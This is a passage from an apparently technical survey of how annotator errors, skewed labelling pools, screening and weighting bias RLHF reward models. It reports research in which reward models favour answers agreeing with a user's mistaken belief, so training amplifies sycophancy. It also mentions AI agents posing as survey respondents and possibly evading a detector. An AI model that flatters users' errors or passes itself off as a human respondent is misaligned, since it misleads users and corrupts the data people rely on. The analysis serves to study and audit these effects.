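Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, studied this amplification when the reward model is perfectly accurate. Without a penalty, a 51 to 49 split among annotators produces a model that always gives the majority's answer, an extreme case they call preference collapse. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that encourages varied outputs, so that the model gives each answer in proportion to the preferences it learned. In the example,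 X would then make up 48.8 percent of outputs, so the original error would remain but would not be amplified.

These percentages describe training that reaches its optimum. Real training only approximates it, so the percentages are best read as showing the direction and rough scale of the effect.

### Error in one direction

Annotators sometimes report liking a response that they don't like, for instance because it sounds more respectable. Let f be the probability that someone who prefers Y records X, and m the probability that someone who prefers X records Y. The group's margin is then

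(1 − m − f)(p − ½) + (f − m)/2

The first term is the same kind of shrinkage as before. The second shifts the recorded rate towards one response by an amount that doesn't depend on what the group wants. In group A, where 40 percent prefer X, suppose a quarter of the other 60 percent report X anyway. The recorded rate for X is then 0.55, which reverses the group's majority. Random flips can reverse a majority only if they affect more than half the votes.

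Errors that favor one option can reverse the majority preference in the pooled data even when every group has the same error rate. If 45 percent of each group prefers X and the rest prefer Y, but a fifth of Y's supporters in each group report X, then 56 percent of all reports favor X.

Directional error is also hard to notice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a reward model can fit the data perfectly while its scores incorporate a consistent bias, such as a habit of choosing familiar formats. Agreement among annotators doesn't rule out this kind of error, because they may all share the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers this possibility for annotators who work under the same conditions, since their errors would then be correlated.

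The best-studied candidate is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that if annotators favour agreement over correction strongly enough on average, the reward model will too, and policy training will then increase sycophancy. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

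The experiment measures reward models' bias toward agreeing with users, which could come from annotators or from a model's failure to recognise a correct answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators could cause it by finding agreement kinder or by sharing the user's misconception. The second cause would vary by group whenever a misconception is more common in one group than in another. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as with thumbs-up buttons.

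### Groups that choose less consistently

A single flip rate treats easy and hard comparisons alike, although people make more mistakes when two answers are close. A common alternative, which Liu and colleagues review, multiplies the difference in utility by a consistency parameter c:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(u(a) − u(b))))

Here u(a) is how much the annotator values answer a. When c is large, her choices nearly always follow her preferences, and when c is zero, she chooses at random.

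Suppose two groups of equal size have opposite preferences of equal strength. The first values X one point less than Y and has a consistency of 2, so it picks X 12 percent of the time. The second values X one point more than Y and has a consistency of 0.5, so it picks X 62 percent of the time. Together they pick X 37 percent of the time, but they would pick it 50 percent of the time if they were equally consistent. With equal starting probabilities and λ at 0.1, X would end up as about half a percent of outputs.

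A developer cannot correct for each group's consistency by estimating it from comparisons alone, because the choice probability depends only on c multiplied by the utility gap. An annotator who picks a over b 73 percent of the time might have a consistency of 1 and a gap of 1, a consistency of 0.5 and a gap of 2, or a consistency of 2 and a gap of 0.5. Asking her a thousand times would give a precise estimate of the product but would not separate its two factors. Xing proves this formally and shows that if errors can also lean in one direction, the same comparisons fit almost any set of scores.

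Methods that estimate a consistency parameter for each annotator usually assume that all annotators share the same underlying scores, so they treat anyone whose choices follow the common ranking less closely as less consistent. If a group has milder or different preferences, these methods will classify its members as unreliable and reduce their influence. The assumption is reasonable for checkable facts, but on questions of value it defines truth as consensus, which pluralists object to.

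People can differ a lot in consistency. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answers, so differences in consistency could not be differences in taste. The consistency parameter ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. These were individuals doing a visual task, and averages for groups of annotators would probably differ by much less.

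Response time may be one source of outside information. In the same experiment, a single choice revealed almost nothing about how far apart the two bars were in quality, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Annotation platforms often record response times. An auditor would have to compare each person with their own usual speed, though, because people reading in a second language may be slow on every item.

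### Pooled training as a Borda count

Real preference data contain more than two responses, and a pooled rate for each pair doesn't directly give a ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the ranking that results when choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's group, flip rate and consistency are hidden context.

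Training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates a point for each rival they outrank. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins matches its recorded number. Suppose X has more recorded wins than Y but a score no higher than Y's. The model would then give X no better chance than Y against any third response, and at most an even chance against Y itself. X's predicted wins could therefore be no higher than Y's, but its recorded wins are higher, so the two would not match for both responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

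The effective weights also apply here. If a group has the same flip rate e on every pair, its Borda margins are all multiplied by 1 − 2e. Pooled training is then a Borda count in which each group's votes are weighted in proportion to w(1 − 2e).

A Borda count differs from an average of utilities even when nobody makes a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the count equals the average percentile at which a response falls in each person's own ranking, so it gives little weight to strong feelings. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of users are well off and lose one point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain ten. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 points but wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so the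 chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that averaging utilities can give control to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

The rule also makes the ranking of two responses depend on how each does against a third. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators find the difference between the second and third easy to see and the other differences hard. At one signal strength Xing considers, the best response beats each of the others about 60 percent of the time, and the second beats the third 88 percent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the second response wins an average of 64 percent of its comparisons and the best only 60, so the reward model ranks the second one first.

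Borda counts are known to give voters a reason to lie, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same reason. Someone who wants her favourite answer to win can vote against its closest rival even when the rival is paired with a much worse answer. If only one group learns to do this, the resulting directional error will be confined to that group.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response. They used a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. A wide spread can help an auditor choose which responses to investigate, but it cannot show whether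 the cause is a difference of opinion, a difference in instructions or a group's errors.

### Limits of better fitting and more questions

Recent theory gives little reason to expect a larger reward model to fix these problems. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest available fit, in KL divergence, to the recorded preference probabilities. If any set of scores can reproduce those probabilities, training with unlimited data will find it. In the two-group example, a perfect fit reproduces the erroneous probability of 0.488.

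Sometimes no set of scores fits all the majority preferences. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. Such cycles can come from pooling people who disagree, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that they can also arise when different qualities dominate different comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a richer reward model can expose more cycles. It distinguishes more responses, which improves the fit, but this also introduces more comparisons that no single ranking can satisfy. In the paper's experiments, the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

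Poor fit is a weak warning sign in practice. Xing tested for cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models, and found somewhat more than chance would produce. But the best single set of scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and the evidence for cycles weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. A dataset can easily pass such a test and still contain the two-group reversal.

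Repeated questions help more, but only with part of the problem. Anonymous comparisons do not determine a population's average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility can be lost as a result when each person makes a single comparison. They describe the standard reward model as representing a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's choices. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility is about c/2 times what any method delivers, where utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone has the same consistency c. If c is 10, that is a factor of five. The factor grows with consistency because very consistent choices show which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Ordinary datasets may be far from this worst-case bound.

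Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeated comparisons would solve this. If each person compares the same pair several times for the same task, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Even a few repeats would be a change from current practice. They note that a January 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their result also requires a consistency parameter, c, that is known and the same for everyone. If one group is less consistent than another, estimates from repeated comparisons will still understate the strength of its preferences, because c and the utility gap still can't be separated.

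### When unequal error is harmless

For a single pair of responses, random flips at rates below one half cannot reverse the ranking if the majority of every group prefers the same response. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B prefer X. After the flips, more than half of each group's labels still favor X, so X stays ahead. If B's flip rate is 20 percent, the pooled share of labels favoring X falls from 0.64 to 0.61, and with λ at 0.1, X still makes up about 99 percent of outputs.

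With many responses, the order of the Borda counts doesn't change if the groups have the same preference rate as each other on every pair, each group's flip rate is constant across pairs, and the mix of groups is also constant across pairs. All margins then shrink by the same factor. Xing's three-response example shows why the last two conditions matter. A developer could violate them by accident, for example by sending most of the medical comparisons to the group that makes the most errors.

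Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another harmless case, in which people do differ. If individual departures from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility, except under some unusual distributions. This condition fails when one response divides people much more than another, as the Pell Grant information does.

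An auditor can use these conditions to narrow down where to estimate each group's flip rate. Random flips at a rate below one half never move a group across the 50 percent line, so with enough votes the recorded rates show which pairs have groups on opposite sides. Estimates are most useful for those pairs. This method fails when error is directional, because directional error can make opposed groups appear to agree.

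## Who did the labelling, and weighting the pool to match a population

A group's influence on a reward model depends on its flip rate and its share of the labels. That share depends on who takes the work, who passes the developer's screening and how much each person labels. A pool that differs greatly from the population can still produce unbiased labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter explain that selection causes bias only when the traits that lead people to take the work also affect the labels they give.

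### When a skewed pool biases the labels

Their example is a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. She is more likely than other people to accept a task to label photos of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in an unclear photo. As an invented illustration, suppose a fifth of the population cycles, and 10 percent of cyclists accept the task, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Suppose also that 70 percent of cyclists and 40 percent of everyone else would report a violation in a certain photo. In the whole population, 46 percent would report one. But cyclists make up 56 percent of the people who accept the task, so 57 percent of the pool would report one.

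The gap follows a general formula:

pool average − population average = covariance(chance of taking part, label) / average chance of taking part

In the example this is 0.0038 / 0.036, or about 11 points. The covariance is zero if cyclists and other people would label the photo alike, or if both groups are equally likely to take part. The error can arise even when every label is exactly what its annotator thinks.

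Preference data are more exposed to this bias than simple factual labels, because opinions vary more with people's traits. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite two studies in which models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions.

### Recruiting, training or weighting

A developer can recruit different people, train annotators so that their traits matter less, or weight the labels afterwards.

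Recruiting a random sample of the population would remove selection bias, but many people have no interest in labelling data, and representative samples are increasingly hard to recruit, even for surveys. Demographic quotas are a cheaper substitute. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared nine samples totalling 13,053 people who had signed themselves up. The samples with quotas resembled the population more closely, in attitudes as well as demographics, but their responses were often less valid, so a quota can raise both a group's share of the labels and its error rate.

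To reduce the influence of annotators' traits, developers can put more varied examples in the instructions, insert test items, give feedback and train annotators to notice their own biases. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter warn that these measures are expensive and hard to scale. The measures make sense when the target value is a checkable fact or a written rule, but when the target is individual truth, meaning each annotator's own view, they teach annotators not to give the opinions that the data should record.

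Weighting needs no new labels and preserves disagreement among labellers, but the developer must record the labellers' relevant traits and know how common those traits are in the target population. Survey researchers routinely weight their samples, whereas machine-learning researchers, according to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, typically don't correct theirs.

### What is known about annotator pools

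The most quoted figures on who labels data for language models are now out of date. In 2022 OpenAI reported that 22 percent of the labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were Filipino and another 22 percent Bangladeshi. More recent figures describe the platforms where researchers and developers recruit. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter summarise studies which found that crowdworkers are younger and more educated than the general population, have lower incomes, and spend more time at home and alone. Time spent alone could plausibly affect what someone wants from a chatbot, but few developers would think to ask annotators about it.

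A developer who describes only a platform's membership can be badly wrong about who did the labelling. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) opened a survey without quotas to workers in three countries on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid study participants. Prolific had 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Britons made up only 32 percent of this pool but 71 percent of the 2,500 people who took the survey, partly because it went live during the British morning. Less experienced workers, those with fewer than 100 approved submissions, were also underrepresented in every country.

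The choice of platform also affects data quality. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Panels that recruit their own members gave better data on nearly all measures than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. If a developer hires Americans through a direct panel and Indonesians through a marketplace, the difference in data quality between the platforms will look like a difference between nationalities.

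### Labels that no person gave

Some answers in online panels come from AI agents, programs that complete the whole task without a human. Estimates of their share conflict. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdwork site, and in 1 percent or less on every other platform they tested. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed a different set of tests, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person.

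Failing such a test does not prove that a modern chatbot gave the answers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the responses that Gordon's team flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all measures, so the flagged cases were probably older, scripted bots. Prolific funded that study and built the detector used in it. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could infiltrate surveys, objected that outsiders cannot check the detector. The detector made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but those covered only five AI systems, and an agent designed to evade it might succeed.

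Some participants also ask chatbots for help. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34 percent of participants on a major platform said they had used AI for open-ended questions. That figure counts people, and the share of all work affected appears to be far smaller. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, to 712,930 of their submissions up to February 2026, and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal answers. About half involved choices, ratings or other bounded formats, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written text does not cover. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 whose instructions demonstrably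 prohibited AI.

The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, because the study selected regular ChatGPT users. Replacing 1 percent of the votes on a comparison can change its pooled rate by at most one percentage point. But 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions, and if one of these workers belongs to a small group, much of that group's recorded preference could come from ChatGPT. Assistance was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and many preference tasks are both. The study's regression did not include demographic traits, so it cannot show whether some groups use AI help more than others.

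### Screening that removes one group more than another

Developers use attention checks, test items, language tests and agreement filters to screen out careless annotators and bots. Any of these can change a group's share of the labels. An attention check hidden in a long English paragraph is harder for second-language readers. People who disagree with the developer's answer to a contested question fail a test item on it. Checks aimed at AI can also exclude people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a video check that 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17 percent of AI agents, but blind annotators might fail it.

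Agreement filters are the riskiest when the target is individual truth, because they remove people for disagreeing. Suppose a developer keeps only annotators who match the majority on at least 15 of 20 items. Members of the larger group match it 85 percent of the time, and members of a minority that makes up 20 percent of the pool match it 70 percent of the time, all of them sincerely. Then 93 percent of the larger group passes but only 42 percent of the minority does, and the minority's share falls from 20 to 10 percent. (Filters based on annotators' consistency with themselves raise separate questions about how steadily groups answer.)

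A screen that removes only error-prone raters can also make the result worse. In the two-group example, group B is 40 percent of the pool and flips a fifth of its votes. Suppose those flips all come from the half of B that reads English poorly. A language test that removes this half eliminates every error but cuts B to a quarter of the pool. The pooled rate for X falls from 0.488 to 0.475, further from the true 0.52. Weighting B back to 40 percent restores 0.52, provided the people who failed the test want the same things as those who passed.

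To check a screen for annotators, an auditor needs the records of people who failed it. Developers usually turn these people away, so they should let at least a random sample of them continue labelling. The auditor can then compare pass rates between groups, and compare the labels of annotators who failed and those who passed within each group.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind from Pew Research Center, which kept everyone in a survey of 11,114 American adults and then worked out whom three screens would have removed. The first screen used trap questions about near-impossible experiences, such as visiting the International Space Station. The second was an automated service that checked people's answers and devices before the survey. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a commercial list of voters.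 The order effect in the table is the average number of points an option gained from appearing first, over 13 questions. Such a gain is a sign of inattention.

| Screen | Respondents removed | Removal rate of Hispanic minus White respondents | Order effect, all adults | Order effect, Hispanic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7 | 12 |
| Trap questions | 18% | 22 points | 3 | 5 |
| Automated service | 48% | 19 points | 4 | 6 |
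| Voter-list matching | 64% | 6 points | 9 | 16 |

Voter-list matching made the data worse, although it looks fairest by pass rates alone. The people who declined to give their name and address were mostly careful respondents. Three percent of them answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed.

Mercer attributes the large gaps for the other two screens to insincere respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic, perhaps because it qualifies them for more surveys, or because they say "yes" to everything and the survey asks about Hispanic origin as a yes/no question. The gaps therefore do not show that Hispanic people answer carelessly. An auditor who dropped the trap questions to protect Hispanic respondents would keep the insincere ones, and weighting the group up would then give their answers more weight.

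Comparing labels gives further evidence. People who click at random will split about evenly between two responses shown in random order. If the removed members of a group lean clearly one way, and give the same answers again after a delay, the screen may be removing real opinions. A lean alone is not enough, because unreliable respondents can also lean one way. In the Pew survey, respondents who gave nonsensical written answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points, although the order of the candidates was random. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, people who said "yes" to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer's explanation is that many of them name the winner.

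Light screening, with good records of who was removed, seems the best compromise. In the comparison of nine opt-in samples, two attention checks early in a study improved the validity of responses without making the sample less representative. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a baseline study and then inviting only the people who gave high-quality answers to the main study. This design could remove a group as easily as any other filter, but researchers could see from the baseline data whom it removed.

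### Population-Aligned Instance Replication

Post-stratification is the simplest form of survey weighting. The analyst divides people into strata, such as age bands, and gives each stratum a weight:

weight = share of the population / share of the pool

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from underrepresented strata until the dataset has the population's proportions. Suppose each item has six labels from type A annotators and three from type B, while the population is half A and half B. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Only their ratio matters, so the developer can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Each A label then appears once and each B label twice, which gives six of each.

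Rounding the weights to whole numbers can erase their effect. With a pool that is 60 percent A and 40 percent B, the weights are 0.83 and 1.25, which both round to 1 and leave the dataset unchanged. Multiplying them by 2.4 first gives exactly 2 and 3, but makes the dataset 2.4 times as large. Using the weights directly in the training loss avoids the problem, and Eckman, Ma and colleagues suggest this as an alternative.

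They tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, sampling 12 annotators' judgements of each. They took the share who called a tweet offensive as its true rate, then invented two types of annotator, one less likely to call it offensive and one more likely, by an equal amount that ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. From these probabilities they generated a balanced dataset, two datasets with too few labels from the more easily offended type, and a copy of one of those two, corrected with PAIR. They did the same for hate speech and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset.

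For offensive language, PAIR corrected the model's calibration error, measured as the average gap between the predicted probability and the true rate. The gap grew with the size of the shift for the unbalanced datasets but not for the corrected one, which gave results close to those of the balanced dataset. The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes/no predictions, barely differed between datasets. For a tweet that most people find offensive, predictions of 60 percent and 80 percent give the same yes/no answer. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the calibration error, which matters for reward models because policy training amplifies small differences in probability.

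The results for hate speech were unstable, and PAIR did not improve calibration. Over part of the range, even the unbalanced datasets did better than the balanced one. Eckman, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. The design probably matters a good deal, because flagging rates cannot fall below zero. If nobody called a tweet hateful, the less sensitive type of annotator never flags it, while a 20-point shift makes the other type flag it 20 percent of the time. A balanced pool then flags it 10 percent of the time, but the calibration measure still uses zero as the true rate, so it penalises balanced data. When the researchers kept only tweets with true rates between 40 and 60 percent, where this cannot happen, PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

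The simulation is close to a best case for weighting, because every difference between annotators came from a type that the researchers knew exactly. They generated each dataset only once. They also tested yes/no classification, so it is still unknown whether PAIR helps a reward model trained on comparisons.

### What weighting leaves uncorrected

Weighting changes how much each group counts but doesn't correct the errors in its labels. In the two-group example, suppose the target population is half A and half B. The true rate for X is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.55. Weighting the recorded labels gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.51. This improves on the unweighted 0.488 because X now gets the higher score, but its margin above 0.5 is only a fifth of the true margin. With the same starting model as before and λ at 0.1, policy training would make X about 60 percent of outputs instead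 of the correct 88 percent. If B's flip rate were above 25 percent, Y would get the higher score even after weighting.

Weighting up a small stratum does not make its estimates more precise. Suppose a group is 10 percent of the population but only 20 of 1,000 annotators, and every annotator supplies the same number of labels. The group's weight is 5. On a question that all 20 answer, the standard error of the group's preference rate is about 11 percentage points if opinion is evenly split. Counting each label five times makes the labels look like the work of 100 people but leaves that uncertainty unchanged. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size of the whole pool from 1,000 to about 750, using the common approximation (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

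Sparse labelling makes this worse. In a real dataset where a group supplies 10 percent of the labels and each item has three labels, about 73 percent of items have no label from that group to copy. The model has to learn the group's preferences from the other 27 percent and generalise. The simulation avoided this problem because every tweet had at least three labels from each type. A group's share of the pool should also be measured in labels instead of people, because a few annotators often supply a large share of the labels.

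Crossing several traits can leave some strata empty. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education and five ethnic groups make 120 strata, an average of about eight annotators each in a pool of 1,000. Survey researchers often use raking instead, which adjusts the weights until the totals for each trait match the population, without requiring every combination to match. They also trim extreme weights, as Mercer did at the 1st and 99th percentiles, accepting some bias to reduce variance. Multilevel regression and poststratification estimates opinion in small groups partly from similar people, then combines the estimates by population share. AI-simulated respondents are a poor way to fill the gaps. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups.

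Traits that nobody recorded are the hardest problem. If cyclists are equally overrepresented among people of every age and sex, weighting the bike-lane pool by age and sex leaves the rate at 57 percent. Weighting by cycling would bring it back to 46 percent, but only if the developer had asked labellers whether they cycle and had a reliable figure for the share of cyclists in the population. In a 2016 comparison of ten online survey samples, Pew Research Center found that a sample's demographic resemblance to the population did not strongly predict its accuracy. *The Accuracy of Measurements* ranked opt-in panels as the least accurate of the survey methods it compared, and demographic post-stratification did not change the ranking.

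The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against claiming that opt-in panels are representative, as Langer (2026) reminded its annual conference. A developer who weights an annotator pool is safer reporting the target population, the traits used for weighting, the source of the population figures, and the number of annotators and the largest weight in each stratum.

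## Whether each group reads the question the same way

Weighting gives each group its proper share of the labels, but pooling them still assumes that every group answered the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that when annotators are asked which response is more helpful, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes that her father has Parkinson's disease. Response X explains the stages of the disease and the usual drugs, while response Y acknowledges how hard the news is and asks how she is coping. The annotator who wants information picks X, the one who wants support picks Y, and neither has made a mistake. If the two readings are common in different groups, the labels will show the groups disagreeing, even if everyone agrees which response is more informative and which is more supportive.

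Asking annotators the same question again does not reveal whether groups read it differently, because someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" will pick the more informative response every time. Annotators can also all find a word clear and still have different meanings in mind. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded mouse movements as people read pairs of responses, used the helpfulness part of a public preference dataset because pilot participants found its instructions more intuitive, but that does not show that they all understood "helpful" the same way.

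### Three levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition, which dates from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the underlying quality, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know how much of the quality an annotator sees in a response, knowing her group should not help us predict her answer any better.

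Analysts usually test this with a model in which each answer depends on the quality in a straight line:

answer = intercept + loading × perceived quality + noise

The loading is how much the answer changes when the perceived quality rises by one unit. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept as the expected answer of someone at the average level of the quality. For ratings with only a few categories, thresholds replace the intercept. A threshold is how much of the quality a person must see before moving up to the next category.

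| Level | What must be the same in every group | What an analyst may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which qualities | Only the general pattern, no scores |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings as well | Correlations and regression slopes |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts or thresholds as well | Group averages |

If one group associates "helpful" with "accurate" and "complete" but another associates it with "kind" and "patient", the configural level fails and the two groups' scores have no common meaning. If both groups have the same mix of qualities in mind but one group's ratings change half as much when those qualities change, the metric level fails. If the only difference is that one group needs to see more of those qualities before it calls anything helpful, only the scalar level fails. According to *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, this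 last failure indicates differential item functioning, and comparing averages requires at least scalar invariance.

Training a reward model on pooled ratings therefore requires scalar invariance. Pairwise comparisons require only equal structure and equal loadings, because a threshold that applies equally to both responses cancels out of the choice between them.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) ran this sequence of tests on 170 annotators, who judged a hateful post and a neutral one against statements such as "This post encourages violence." Answers from annotators older and younger than 33 passed the tests for equal loadings and equal intercepts. They failed only a fourth, stricter test, which also requires the answers to scatter equally in both groups. Sang and Stanton infer that older annotators hold different beliefs about violent content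 and groundless accusations. The result does not establish this, since unequal scatter can come from carelessness, and the groups' averages can still be compared despite it. Passing the other tests is also weak evidence that the groups read the statements the same way, because the older group had only 27 annotators, too few to reveal a moderate difference in intercepts.

### Testing one question for differential item functioning

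Differential item functioning means that groups answer one item differently although they agree on the underlying quality. To test for it, an auditor needs annotators who have answered several related questions about the same response. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for example, 11,143 annotators rated social media comments by answering ten questions about each, on qualities such as insult, humiliation and violence.

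1. Pick the question to test, such as "How harmful is this response?", and a set of other questions to match on.
2. For each annotator and response, add up the answers to the matching questions. This matching score, S, stands for how severe the response looks to that annotator.
3. Fit an ordinal logistic model, where G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B:

   log odds of a rating of k or higher = a(k) + b·S + c·G + d·S·G

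The analyst fits the model first with S alone, then adds the group term c, then the interaction d. If there were no real difference between groups, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding a term would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. The analyst also reports the sizes of c and d, because even trivial differences will be statistically significant in a very large dataset.

The comparison in step 4 treats ratings as independent, so it needs an adjustment when the same annotator supplies many of them. An auditor who tests 20 questions at the 5 percent level should also expect about one false alarm.

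Suppose annotators in both groups see a response as equally severe, and half of group A calls it harmful, so the log odds in group A are zero. In group B the threshold for "harmful" is 0.5 logits (units of log odds) higher, so c is −0.5 and the share of group B that calls the response harmful is 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 38 percent. Anyone who looked only at the raw rates would conclude that group B is more tolerant. The distortion is greatest for borderline cases. Where 95 percent of group A calls a response harmful, the same shift lowers the share in group B only to 92 percent.

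The interaction term detects a fault that can be completely absent from the averages. Suppose the slope b is 1 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Two units above the midpoint, 88 percent of A and 77 percent of B say "harmful". Two units below it, 12 percent of A and 23 percent of B do. Over a set of responses balanced around the midpoint, the two groups would have the same average.

Sample size is the practical obstacle. An auditor would need about 250 annotators from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 50 and 38 percent on a single response. Each response usually gets only about three labels, so the auditor has to pool many responses and assume that the shift between groups is the same for all of them.

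Most preference datasets contain only one question, so an auditor has no other answers to match annotators on. The auditor can instead ask a subset of annotators three more questions about each pair of responses: which is more informative, which is more supportive and which is more practical. The auditor can then predict the "helpful" choice from those three answers, with a group interaction on each. If the "supportive" answer predicts the choice in group B but not in group A, the groups mean different things by "helpful".

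A good overall correlation does not make the test unnecessary. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared human annotators with nine language models on the hate speech corpus. They used a Rasch model, a relative of the one above, in which the log odds of choosing a category over the one below it are

comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − category threshold

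The human and AI scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the AI scale, and the overall "hate speech" question sat lower on it. Agreement was no better as a guide. The models agreed well on the violence question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), yet its category thresholds were out of order, a sign that the rating scale was not working as intended. (The severity term shifts a rater's answers to every question alike, so it describes a response style.)

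### When the matching questions share the fault

The matching score represents perceived severity only if the matching questions work the same way in both groups, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 logits higher in group B for every question, including "harmful". Members of B then get lower matching scores than members of A who see the same severity, so the test compares them with members of A who see less severity. This mismatch cancels the effect of the higher threshold on "harmful", and the test finds no difference between the groups. If instead the matching questions have the higher threshold and "harmful" does not, the test flags "harmful", the one sound question, and group B wrongly appears more inclined to see harm. More data will not help, because each answer depends only on perceived severity minus the threshold, and raising both by the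 same amount for everyone in group B leaves every probability unchanged.

Sachdeva and Boudol faced a version of this problem. To compare the human and AI scales, they had to align them at one question, the one about sentiment. If the models treat that question unusually, every other question appears shifted by the same amount, but the distances between those other questions remain correct.

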